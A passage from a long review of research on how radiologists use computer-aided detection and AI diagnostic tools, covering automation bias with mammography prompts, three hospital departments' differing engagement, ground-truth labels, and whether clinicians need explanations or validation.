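The two columns come from different people, and the researchers could not assign them to the groups at random because they planned the unaided readings only after seeing the results with the tool, so the groups may have differed from the start. Readers with the tool did worse even on the cancers it had marked, though not significantly, and they also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, as one would expect if they were simply more reluctant to recall. But general reluctance does not easily explain why the gap grew from nine points on correctly marked cancers to 21 points on unprompted ones. The largest gap is based on only five cancers, so its size is uncertain. Its direction is easier to trust, because other researchers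 have found the same thing without using separate groups. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without such a tool. With it, they were less likely to pick up visible cancers that it had not marked.

The readers had some reason to find an unprompted film reassuring. Each of the original trial's three sets contained only one or two unprompted cancers and six to 11 unprompted healthy cases, so a reader who assumed that an unprompted case was healthy would have been right more than four times in five. In the new set, which had nine unprompted cancers and 18 unprompted healthy cases, she would have been right only two times in three.

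The habit still had some benefit in the new set. Compared with readers without the tool, readers with it each made about one fewer false recall on unprompted healthy cases, but missed about one more of the five unprompted cancers. In ordinary screening, unprompted healthy women far outnumber women with unprompted cancers, so the same habit would probably prevent many false recalls for each additional cancer missed. Some people might accept that trade-off, but nobody had asked the readers to make it, and the tool was meant to find more cancers.

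Ordinary screening would also make the habit very hard to unlearn. Cancer is so rare that almost every unprompted film a reader sees will be healthy, and each one seems to confirm the rule. Almost every prompted film will be healthy too, but readers have to work to clear those.

Ten of the 20 readers who used the tool on the new set returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when the proportion had more than doubled. Five found the prompts more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting. The readers had not updated their biography of the tool to reflect a large change in its performance, and some had taken the change for an improvement. The PROMAM readers had done better when they corrected an estimate from their training, but they had far more cases to learn from, and PROMAM did not suddenly get worse.

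### Overlooked or explained away

A missing prompt could mislead a reader in several ways. She might search an unprompted film less carefully and never see the cancer. She might notice a doubtful feature, then dismiss it because the tool had not marked it. The handbook chapter also suggests that a reader who knows prompts are coming may be quicker to pass a doubtful feature on her first look, expecting a prompt to bring her back to it if necessary. She would then recall fewer women than she would have without the tool, even though she never knowingly changed her mind because of a missing prompt.

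These possibilities call for different remedies. If readers are searching less carefully, requiring them to mark their findings before they see the prompts might help. This would help less with a reader who has already relaxed her standards because she expects the prompts.

In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues reported finding no evidence of careless searching in the trial or the follow-up. They considered it plausible that readers used the absence of a prompt to settle doubts about features they had already seen, and fieldworkers had watched some readers do this. But recall decisions alone cannot show whether this explanation is right, because they do not show which part of the film worried the reader.

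The researchers therefore created a database from 5,839 of the forms on which readers had marked suspicious areas during the trial. These forms covered 59 of the cancers. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader was right to recall the woman but had done so because of something harmless. The proportion was much the same with and without the tool.

As the tool's designers intended, readers were more likely to examine a cancer if the tool had marked it. They were also more likely to judge a marked cancer malignant, even if they had noticed it without the tool. Readers were less likely to detect an unmarked cancer, or to think it malignant, with the tool than without it. The database does not fully separate cases where readers searched carelessly from cases where they noticed a cancer and then doubted it, but it does show that the tool's prompts influenced readers' judgement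 as well as their attention.

When Alberdi presented these results at a conference in Barcelona in 2008, a radiologist in the audience objected that prompts are meant to make readers more suspicious, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. The objection has some force, because if a tool marks cancers more often than similar-looking harmless tissue, its marks are evidence and readers should not disregard them. But the ImageChecker's prompts were too unreliable for the use readers made of them. False prompts also made readers more suspicious of harmless features, and this effect outweighed the benefit of the true prompts.

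Missing prompts raise the same difficulty. The tool's official labelling warned users against dismissing a finding because the tool had not marked it. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers can obey this warning, because much of their skill works through habits they are not aware of. They also doubt that readers should always obey it, because a missing prompt from a good tool carries some information. They would prefer a procedure that gives a missing prompt roughly the right weight. Working out that weight would take figures on how often the tool misses each kind of cancer, and no reader could collect these figures from her own cases.

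### Which readers the tool helped

The trial's average may also have concealed differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, scored each of the 50 readers on how well she told cancers from healthy cases without the tool:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls sick and healthy women at the same rate scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues also scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They then built two statistical models, one of the readings with prompts and one of the readings without them, to estimate the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the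 two estimates was the effect of the tool.

In the models, the tool appeared to help weaker readers with easier cancers and hinder stronger readers with difficult ones. The raw decisions showed the same pattern. Among the 44 less discriminating readers, sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most discriminating readers, sensitivity for the 15 most difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Without the tool, these six caught about 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers about 29%. With it, the six caught about 26%, so they lost their entire advantage.

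A plausible explanation is that weaker readers would have missed most of the difficult cancers anyway, so a missing prompt could not make their results much worse. The best readers made more correct judgements that a missing prompt could lead them to abandon. They also had the most reason to override the tool on difficult cancers, because it was usually wrong about those cancers.

But the evidence for this is thin. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the models' results, and the fall among the best readers is about 13 decisions out of 89. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the trial, had found no sign that the tool affected more and less able readers differently.

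Chance may also have contributed. People who come top in one test usually do slightly worse in the next, because luck helped them the first time, and the six best readers were ranked on the same readings that served as the comparison. Povyakalo and colleagues think this effect was small, on the grounds that readers' ability scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. But that relation fell only just short of significance (p=0.08), so the result gives their view only limited support.

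The finding that the ImageChecker made difficult cancers harder to detect is more robust than the finding that it did so mainly for the best readers. By the same logic, cancers that many readers missed without the tool should have seemed slightly easier to detect on another reading, because some of the misses were bad luck. Instead, they seemed harder to detect with the tool.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that readers might have used the prompts better with more time to get used to them. Alberdi and colleagues are sceptical of the general idea that users stop making such errors as they learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses. Readers learn from experience that a tool can fail, but also that it is usually reliable. They learn to recognise its failures mainly on the kinds of case that they read well themselves, where they need it least. Nobody followed these readers for long enough to find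 out who was right, but the follow-up results fit Alberdi and colleagues' view better. All 20 readers who used the tool on the new set had already used it throughout the trial, and that experience may have taught them to trust a film without prompts.

### From private biography to shared record

The lesson for organisations, Procter and colleagues argue, is that a tool's biography is likely to be partial and inaccurate if it exists only in a reader's head, because she has put it together from outputs without knowing how the tool works. She understands a mammogram much better because she knows how X-rays and breast tissue produce the picture. Similarly, Goodwin's archaeologists could discard the lines on a map and keep the dots because they knew where both had come from.

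The argument depends on what sociologists call accounts, the ways in which people make their actions understandable to others. A formal account makes sense outside the situation that produced it. For instance, a doctor who was not there can consult a completed screening form years later. A situated account fits a particular occasion and listener. A reader who has to explain why she recalled a woman can look at the film with whoever is asking, and try another explanation if the first one fails. Often the reader doesn't need to explain, because any competent colleague can see what she is doing and why. Procter and colleagues call this natural accountability. For example, a radiologist who sees another swing a pen in an arc across a film does not need to ask what it is for.

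The ImageChecker could offer very little explanation for its prompts. A prompt was equivalent to writing "suspicious" on the form without giving a reason. A first reader writes notes for a second reader who shares her training, and mentions only what that colleague will need. The tool marked everything that met its criteria and left the reader to decide which marks mattered. If she disagreed with a prompt, she had to work out the reason for it as well as her own reason for rejecting it. Procter and colleagues conclude that such a tool could not have taken the first reader's place, although some of its promoters had hoped it would.

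They propose turning the biography into a shared record. It would store every case the system had classified, what clinicians decided, how they justified it, and eventually what was wrong with the patient. A clinician with a doubtful case could search for similar ones and see how well the system had classified them. If she found none, she would have a reason to trust the system less. The hospital could use the same record to check whether the system's performance was changing over time.

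Surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and nurses could also discuss the record at the meetings where they plan each patient's treatment. In the breast clinic that Procter and colleagues observed, each specialist at these meetings presented findings that the others could question, and a clinician wrote down the decision during the meeting. Clinicians could challenge an AI system's result in the same way if someone had the information to answer their questions about it.

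The best argument for such a record is that readers and the tool missed some of the same cancers, and no single reader hears about enough of these cases to notice a pattern. A screening programme could find one by recording every cancer that appeared between visits, along with what the tool had marked on the earlier film. It could then tell readers how strongly the absence of prompts suggested that a film showed no cancer.

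A record alone would not change what readers do, though. The readers in the trial knew the tool was fallible and had training on its mistakes, but missing prompts apparently still influenced them. Procter and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they admit that keeping such a record up to date could take some of the time AI was supposed to save.

They also blame the tool's failure to improve screening partly on its inability to explain its prompts. That may be true, but nobody compared the tool with a version that could. Taylor and colleagues suggest other causes, such as its many false prompts and its weakness on subtle cancers. Explanations would not have fixed either problem.

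### Old software

Procter and colleagues argue that even an accurate system's performance varies, and that clinicians will have trouble noticing this unless the system can account for its results. They are answering the objection that the ImageChecker was an old program with a very high rate of false prompts, and that a modern system that is nearly always right may not need repair or a biography. They add that doctors have to justify their decisions however good their tools are. A radiologist who recalls a woman on the advice of an AI system as accurate as herself still has to be able to explain the recall to the surgeon. This obligation has not changed since the fieldwork, although screening has moved from film to digital images.

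The reply is convincing about accountability, but the trial's numbers still depend on how often this tool was wrong and on which cancers. The 12-point gap in sensitivity was measured on films chosen because an old program had failed on them, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a newer program.

The underlying problem may well persist with better software, however. As a system becomes more accurate, readers have more reason to be reassured when it marks nothing, and they see fewer of its failures. When it does miss a cancer, detection then depends on a reader who has good reason not to expect one.

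## Three radiology departments in one American hospital: why only one learned to use its AI tool

In 2019 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital used AI tools much newer than the ImageChecker, but they still disagreed with the tools most of the time. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments at the hospital, which they call Urbanside. Only the radiologists in the lung cancer department regularly changed their diagnoses because of their tool. Those who looked for breast cancer or assessed children's bone age mostly ignored theirs.

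Over ten months the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Urbanside trains doctors, so its radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to students while the researchers listened. The software stayed the same throughout the study because American regulations did not allow an approved tool to keep learning from new cases.

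All three tools used neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples. They had good published results, and their outputs came without explanations. In each department, the radiologist formed her own opinion before she considered the tool's output.

### Lung cancer: checking the scan again

A chest CT scan shows the body as a stack of thin slices. The radiologist looks for nodules, small lumps that appear as white circles, but a scan can contain hundreds of white circles that are normal tissue or bone. She scrolls quickly through slices 5 mm thick, then more slowly through slices of 1 mm. When a circle worries her, she follows it from slice to slice, because a nodule stops abruptly while a blood vessel continues. She changes the contrast to help tell tissues apart. She then measures each nodule and compares it with older scans. One radiologist stopped worrying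 about a 3 mm nodule when she found that it had also measured 3 mm five years earlier.

Next she clicks an icon, and the display jumps to the tool's first prompt, a circle around a spot on the scan. Sometimes the tool has missed a nodule she found. More often it has marked a place she passed over, and she has no idea why.

The lung radiologists responded by going back to the scan. They zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the slices around it, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this AI interrogation, the practices experts use to relate an AI result to their own judgement and work out why the two differ. One radiologist, Dr T, had passed over three places that the tool marked. After examining each, he added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. Another, Dr F, quickly recognised two unexpected marks as bits of bone that stick out into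 the chest and can look like nodules. AI interrogation is similar to repair, the sense-making that sociologists saw among ImageChecker users, but here the radiologists regularly changed their diagnosis as a result.

"Interrogation" is a slightly misleading word, because the tool can't answer questions. Dr T looked again at the three spots the tool had circled and judged whether he could now see a nodule in them, but he never learned which features had led the tool to circle them. Checking the spots was enough to decide about the patient. Over many cases, it also taught radiologists something about the tool, such as its tendency to mark bone.

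Interrogation took time, and the lung radiologists were busy too, but they thought it was worthwhile because they had seen the tool find nodules they had missed. When a technical fault kept the AI results for one scan from loading, Dr V messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another case while she waited. She eventually wrote her report without the results, but reluctantly, because, she explained, "every now and then it picks up something real".

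Radiologists also felt much more certain when neither they nor the tool had found a nodule. They may have been too reassured, because readers using the ImageChecker tended to miss the same cancers as the tool. The researchers had no way to check whether this was also true at Urbanside, but if it was, agreement with the tool was weaker evidence of a healthy lung than it seemed.

### Breast cancer: a quick look and a dismissal

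Each breast radiologist read images from more than 100 women a day, spending less than three minutes on each woman's four two-dimensional and four three-dimensional images. Judging whether an abnormality might be cancer was harder than finding it. That judgment also depended on the woman's medical and family history, and colleagues often disagreed about it.

The radiologist then clicked once to display the tool's prompts. A star meant a mass, a triangle calcification, and a plus sign both. As in the lung department, most disagreements were about extra prompts. The radiologist would usually glance at the marked place and move on. One said that she would "blow so many things off", because the tool marked ordinary scars and calcifications that had not changed for years. Another could not understand why it had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical to her. Twenty years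 earlier, PROMAM's prompts on calcified arteries had puzzled radiologists in Edinburgh just as much.

Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as use without engagement, but some of their examples suggest that the radiologists had good reasons. Dr Z dismissed a prompt because she had already seen the mass and knew it was on images from a couple of years before. She had examined the tissue, as the PROMAM researchers wanted readers to do before dismissing a prompt. Dr I said that the absence of a prompt could never justify cancelling a biopsy. Readers using the ImageChecker were supposed to show the same caution, according to its labelling, but many apparently could not. But radiologists who expect a tool to mark every scar may start to dismiss such prompts by type, as some readers did with PROMAM.

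Ignoring the tool may also have led to unnecessary visits for healthy women. Dr L once read new images of a woman whom a colleague had called back the week before. She noticed that the tool had not marked the area that worried her colleague, and on the new images she judged the area benign. If she was right, the tool had been correct not to mark it, and the woman could have been spared the visit. Such cases were not unusual, but nobody followed these women for long enough to know how many of the benign judgements were correct.

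### Bone age: a number with nothing to examine

Doctors who treat children with delayed growth want to know how mature the children's bones are, partly to decide whether to give them growth hormone. The radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with an atlas that has one standard picture for each year of age, and chooses the closest match. She then checks a table to see whether the result is normal for a child of that age. Urbanside's paediatric radiologists considered these assessments simple and did seven or eight a day among dozens of other cases.

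Their tool produced an age, such as 11 years 8 months, and a finding of normal or abnormal. It entered both in the draft report, which opened on a side monitor along with the X-ray. The radiologist's assessment roughly matched the tool's in about a third of cases.

Dr D once judged a boy to be between 8 and 9 and then saw that the tool put him close to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the atlas to find out why, but she had just used the same pictures and learned nothing new from them. She kept her original answer. On another occasion, she and Dr A tried to work out whether the tool took account of the wrist bones, which radiologists at Urbanside tended to give less weight than the fingers, but neither of them knew. Dr R thought the tool's ages were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but could not say what was wrong, or even whether the mistake was the tool's. Because radiologists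 could see no pattern in the tool's errors, they could not build up a biography of it the way users of PROMAM and the ImageChecker had done.

Many of the disagreements probably made no difference to treatment, because two age estimates a year apart can both be normal for the same child. Frequent disagreements are therefore compatible with published studies in which the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases.

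### What made the difference

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' main doubt | Have I missed a nodule? | Is this abnormality cancer? | Little doubt before seeing the AI result |
| AI output | A circle on a spot | A shape on a spot | An age and a verdict |
| What they could check afterwards | Neighbouring slices, contrast, older scans | Zoom, other views, older images | The same X-ray and atlas |
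| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at it and moved on | Looked again and kept their own answer |

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affect whether professionals question an AI result: whether the tool reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other material they can examine. These suggestions are reasonable, but the three departments differed in all of these ways, so we can't tell from them which matters most. Lack of material doesn't explain why the breast department failed to learn to use its tool, because it had plenty of images to consult. Time pressure was worst there, but the lung radiologists were also overworked.

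Whether the tool's output addressed the radiologist's main doubt may be just as important. A lung radiologist was mainly afraid of overlooking a nodule, and a circle showed her where to look again. A breast radiologist had often already seen the marked feature and wanted to know what it was, which a star or triangle could not show her. In bone age assessment, the tool mostly created doubt where there had been little.

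Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung department's practice engaged augmentation. Augmentation is the usual term for AI that adds to an expert's abilities instead of replacing the expert. Use is engaged if the expert tries to understand the AI result and is willing to change her mind, even if she overrules it. It is unengaged if she opens the result and then ignores or accepts it without much thought. The researchers argue that unengaged use is close to automation, which is true of a radiologist who accepts every result. But in their examples from the breast and bone age departments, radiologists ignore the results, which amounts to working without the AI.

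Engagement is also different from calibrated reliance. The lung radiologists changed their diagnoses and felt more confident in them, but the researchers did not measure whether the new diagnoses were more accurate. If the two spots that Dr T added were harmless, he both engaged with the tool and over-relied on it. A breast radiologist who ignored a false prompt made the right decision without engaging. Lebovitz and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that engaged experts who often accept AI results may adopt the tool's errors. A proper test would have been fairly easy to design at Urbanside, because radiologists already formed an opinion before considering the AI result. The researchers could have recorded the diagnosis before and after that step and compared both with the patient's outcome.

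### Accurate compared with what?

Finding out what happened to the patient is hard, and developers often avoid it. They instead measure a tool against labels, also called ground truth, which are the answers they treat as correct. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how 23 managers at Urbanside, most of them still practicing radiologists, discovered what this meant for five tools they were thinking of adopting. The researchers observed 31 of the managers' meetings.

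The managers began with the published scores. For most of the tools, the score was the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect. For the program that outlined brain tumours, it was a similar measure of how well its outlines matched those of experts.

| Tool | Published score | Source of the correct answers | After the hospital's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Went forward |
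| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines drawn by experts and approved by a neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Went forward |
| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Unclear |

All five tools did worse than expected when the managers tested them at Urbanside. One manager complained that the brain tumour program's outline "takes half the scalp with it". To find out why, the managers compared how the tools and radiologists reached their answers. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no information about the patient. In the mammogram study, the radiologists worked without earlier images so that they and the software would have the same information. In practice, failing to look at them would count as malpractice.

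Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem as a gap between know-what and know-how. Know-what is an answer someone can write down, such as "malignant" or "9 years". Know-how is the skill experts use to reach an answer they can defend, for example by comparing old images, asking for another scan or consulting a colleague. A label records the answer but not the skill. It also leaves out any doubt the expert had, as the forms at Goodwin's field school did.

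This criticism applies best to the three tools whose labels were simply experts' opinions. The mammogram tool's developers had biopsy results, so the missing images probably harmed the labels less than the radiologists' scores, and those lower scores made the software look better by comparison. The hospital's own tests had a similar weakness, because managers mostly checked the tools against the opinions of one or two Urbanside radiologists. One manager asked of the radiologist's reading, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" A poor result could mean that the tool was wrong or that local experts used different standards.

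The managers nevertheless went ahead with the three tools whose labels were opinions. Their way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything seemed better, and they hoped the bone age tool would help improve an uncertain method. The triage tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so its mistakes seemed tolerable as long as it did not miss urgent cases. They saw no benefit in the two breast tools that would justify the risk of new errors.

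The two studies describe bone age assessment differently. Radiologists in the department called it straightforward, while managers who looked into it found that experts often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier readings. These accounts can both be true, because a radiologist who works alone with an atlas may feel certain when nobody shows her a second opinion. When the tool's reading differed from hers, she had no way of telling which of them was wrong.

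A randomised trial of a similar tool gives some idea of how much accuracy and time radiologists might lose by ignoring theirs. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, reports that 93 radiologists at six American centres assessed 792 hand X-rays with AI and 739 without. Their average error, measured against a panel of four experts, was 5.4 months with AI and 6.0 months without. Errors of more than a year fell from 13% to 9.3%, and the typical reading took 102 seconds instead of 142. At one centre, however, the radiologists, who were the most accurate group in the trial, became less accurate with AI because they replaced its accurate answers with worse ones more often than radiologists elsewhere did.

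So Urbanside's paediatric radiologists probably lost a little accuracy by ignoring their tool. David Rubin, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought the improvement was too small to matter to patients. He also wanted developers to stop training such tools on radiologists' opinions. The trial itself used the opinions of a panel of radiologists as its standard, so it shows that AI brought radiologists' judgements closer to the panel's, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

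### Do clinicians need reasons, or only a good record?

A leader of AI research at Urbanside told the researchers that tools don't have to explain anything as long as users can see that they perform well. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the philosophical version of this position the Validation View. According to this view, a clinician is justified in using a tool's output if the tool has passed the same kind of tests for safety and reliability as drugs and medical devices. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody has fully explained, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs work. According to the opposing Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced the output.

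Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, defend transparency because it helps doctors learn. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while an AI system recommends another. If she can see that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, she can investigate, and may learn about a genetic risk she had overlooked or discover that the system has made one of its rare mistakes.

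If the system is opaque but more accurate than doctors, she is more likely to be wrong when she keeps to her own judgement against it. But if she defers, she acts against her judgement without knowing what is wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues consider a loss of integrity. She also cannot fully account for her decision.

The choice between deferring to an AI system and overriding it is closer than the system's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the AI is right in 90% of cases and a clinician in 85%, that both answer yes-or-no questions, and that their mistakes are independent. The AI is right and the clinician wrong in 13.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.15), and the reverse happens in 8.5% (0.10 × 0.85). So when they disagree, the AI is right only 61% of the time (13.5/22), though this figure rises if they tend to make the same mistakes. A clinician who knows only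 these two accuracy rates should still defer, but fairly modest evidence from the patient or the image could justify overriding the system.

An explanation could supply such evidence, but it might also be useless or misleading. Lim and colleagues discuss a system that recommends palliative care partly because the patient likes badminton. They say this detail may be a sign of an active life, which the doctor could ask the patient about. They also say better design and training would make explanations easier to use. They are more worried about a second program that invents plausible justifications for whatever the first one recommends. They compare it to a doctor who hires a skilled speaker to defend all her decisions, good and bad.

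Holm describes two objections to explanations that software produces after the fact. The first is that a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that affected the output most, shows which area mattered but not what mattered about it, so the clinician will probably assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. The second is that such explanations are simplified stand-ins for what the software really does. Holm answers that the ideal gas law is also a simplification and still helps people understand how gases behave.

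The technology existed to produce heat maps for the algorithm behind Urbanside's bone age tool, but the hospital had not installed it. A heat map might have shown Dr A and Dr D whether the wrist bones affected the result, but it would not have shown how the tool got from those bones to 11 years 8 months, or whether that age was correct.

Holm defends explanations on the grounds that patients take part in the decision. If an opaque system recommends that a woman have both breasts removed, her doctor needs to be able to tell her why this is better than the alternatives, and the system's accuracy rate is not an adequate answer. Holm accepts that a good record may be enough for other decisions. Lim and colleagues think that transparency is valuable but not always necessary, and that hospitals have to weigh it against accuracy. They think it may be less valuable in an emergency, when doctors have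 little time to think about reasons.

The lung department shows that clinicians can engage critically with a tool that gives no reasons. Its radiologists found their own reasons on the scan for accepting or rejecting a prompt. The breast and bone age departments show that a good published record doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use a tool, contrary to what the research leader expected. However, the Validation View is about what clinicians would be justified in doing, not what they actually do.

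The managers' experience is a bigger problem for that view. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, but several of these tools had only been shown to agree with experts, and all five disappointed when used in a new hospital. The comparison with drugs works only for tools that have passed tests as good as drug trials.

Even then, a clinician would have to decide what to do when she disagreed with the tool about a particular patient. A radiologist can check a circle on a scan by looking at the lung, but she cannot check an age of 11 years 8 months that way, and a doctor may have no quick way to check a recommended treatment. An explanation would be more useful in those last two cases.

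## Scan-reading tools in everyday use: what radiologists say they have learned, and what they rarely get to see

By 2023, 40 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were using Veye Lung Nodules, a program that finds and measures small lumps on chest CT scans. It does much the same job as the tool in Urbanside's lung department, and radiologists who use it say they know where it tends to fail. Farič, Hinder and colleagues (2023) interviewed 39 people in 2022 for *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, including 22 hospital staff, most of them radiologists. Their hospitals had used the program for six months to more than five years.

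### Blind spots that readers can name

One consultant named two blind spots. The program performed badly where blood vessels run into the mediastinum, the central part of the chest between the lungs, and could miss even large masses there. It was also poor at detecting growths inside the main airways. The consultant said that readers knew this and so checked both areas with particular care. A radiologist in Belgium had learned to ignore the program's marks on blood vessels and on pleural plaques, which are harmless thickenings of the membrane around the lungs. Knowing the blind spots is especially valuable because readers then know where the absence of a mark means very little.

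The hospitals' radiologists had a good way to learn the program's strengths and weaknesses, because they could test it on the standard sets of scans they already used from time to time to test themselves. Farič and colleagues conclude that users relied on the program's marks "selectively and appropriately". The interviews support "selectively", since users described which marks they dismissed and which areas they rechecked. But "appropriately" depends on the users' own accounts, because the researchers collected no figures on the program's performance. These users may also have been unusually satisfied. The developer supplied the first contacts at each hospital and gave these hospitals more help than later customers are likely to get, and 27 clinicians did not answer the invitation to take part.

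A consultant at another hospital had stopped adjusting the images to make nodules stand out, expecting the program to find them, and went back to the unmarked images only when one of the program's marks looked doubtful. This selective checking is good at exposing false alarms, but a nodule the program misses has no mark to prompt the reader to go back.

Radiologists in Thailand describe similar habits with tools that mark abnormalities on chest X-rays. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists who had used such tools daily for four years. Several radiologists read the X-ray and form an opinion before opening the AI result, then return to the X-ray to compare. One said that with use they learn where the tool often goes wrong, and recheck those findings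 more carefully.

The recurring errors the radiologists listed were false alarms, in which the tools mistook nipple shadows, heart monitor wires and quirks in the image of a bone for disease. One radiologist could guess where false marks would appear because doctors learn in training what normal anatomy and common artefacts look like. Another, who had used the tool daily for four years, said they knew which findings it was good and bad at. But a colleague who had used it daily for just as long still wanted somebody to tell her roughly how accurate it was and where its strengths and weaknesses lay. Radiologists can learn a tool's common false alarms in four years, but that may not be long enough to learn what it misses.

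### Five hundred false alarms and three misses

An invented example shows why. A radiologist reads 5,000 screening scans a year, and 6 patients in every 1,000 have cancer. Her tool misses 10% of the cancers and falsely marks 10% of the normal scans.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| No cancer | 497 | 4,473 | 4,970 |
| All scans | 524 | 4,476 | 5,000 |

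The radiologist sees about ten false marks a week, so within a few months she has seen the common types many times. Over a year the tool misses three cancers, and some of those may be discovered only months or years later.

Even if she heard about every miss, she would not learn much from three. A tool that missed 20% of cancers would miss six in an average year, but in about one year in eight it would miss three or fewer by chance. She also needs to know which kinds of cancer it misses, and if there are several kinds, she may wait years to see two misses that are alike. According to Farič and colleagues, users got to know the lung program within three months. In three months the reader in the example would see about 124 false marks, and the tool would probably miss one cancer at most. Lung nodules are much more common than cancers at breast screening, so users of the lung program have more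 chances to see it miss one.

The example also shows why a fairly accurate tool can seem useless. It is right about 90% of the healthy patients and 90% of those with cancer, yet only 27 of the 524 scans it marks, about 5%, show cancer. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, call this the "accuracy paradox". They surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for an American practice and had a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

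In their written comments, 22 radiologists complained about false alarms and only four about missed bleeds. They could name causes of the false alarms, such as calcium deposits, head movement, and streaks in the image near the skull. They seemed less sure about misses. Only 21 agreed that the program correctly identified most bleeds, although 28 agreed that it rarely missed an important one. Both could be true if the program missed many unimportant bleeds, but the radiologists may simply have been guessing. The program probably did make many more false alarms than misses, so the small number of complaints about misses doesn't prove that radiologists failed to notice them.

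Only two of the 65 said they trusted the program when it conflicted with their first impression. A reader who never trusted it in those cases could not benefit when it marked a bleed she had overlooked. But 23 said the program made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, so some of them presumably looked again when it surprised them. They may have taken "trust" to mean accepting a mark without checking it.

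Radiologists can learn about a tool's misses much faster by testing it on scans with known diagnoses than through daily work. If the reader in the example tried her tool on 100 proven cancers, she would see about ten misses, as many as in more than three years of screening. Readers could also pool their experience, as Procter and colleagues proposed. Ten readers like her would together encounter about 30 misses a year.

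Farič and colleagues found that the hospitals with the lung program did not share figures on false positives or misses, partly because of rules about handling data. To learn from another hospital's figures, a hospital would also need to know that hospital's settings and software version. The developer could adjust the program's sensitivity and specificity for each hospital, and at one hospital a system upgrade caused a configuration problem that made the program perform worse.

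### What the software does not know about the patient

Radiologists who know what information a tool lacks can predict some of its errors without counting them. For *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) studied radiologists in French hospitals and screening centres over 18 months in 2019 and 2020. They spent about 20 hours watching three trainee doctors use a chest X-ray tool, and interviewed five radiologists who had worked with a mammography tool for about a year.

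The mammography tool scored each examination out of ten, with higher scores meaning that cancer was more likely. It often gave a 9 or a 10 to a breast with a scar from an earlier operation. The radiologist knew about the operation and could recognise the scar, but the tool had only the image. A radiologist who understands this can expect the same mistake in every patient who has had breast surgery.

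An Indian team had designed the chest X-ray tool mainly to detect tuberculosis. It could label cavities in a lung as tuberculosis, but other diseases also cause cavities. In one such case, a trainee ruled out tuberculosis based on the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes about pneumonia. A Thai radiologist told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that such labels could be misleading when a tool took no account of the patient's circumstances.

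Sometimes the trainee and the tool gave the same answer for different reasons. One X-ray showed very large lungs, which can be a sign of emphysema but are normal in some tall, thin people. The tool labelled the image normal, and the trainee agreed only after checking the patient's build, age and reason for coming to hospital. On another X-ray that the tool labelled normal, a radiologist saw signs of a bronchial syndrome. The tool could not report that condition, so a "normal" result meant only that it had detected none of the findings on its list.

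Detection tools also lack a radiologist's judgment about what to leave out. One radiologist left some tiny nodules out of a report because he thought they were harmless and feared that the referring doctor would order needless tests. A consultant told Farič et al. that colleagues who knew the guidelines less well might send patients for repeat scans because of every nodule the lung program found. Even if the program identified the nodules correctly, those colleagues would be relying on it too much by assuming that every nodule it marked needed follow-up.

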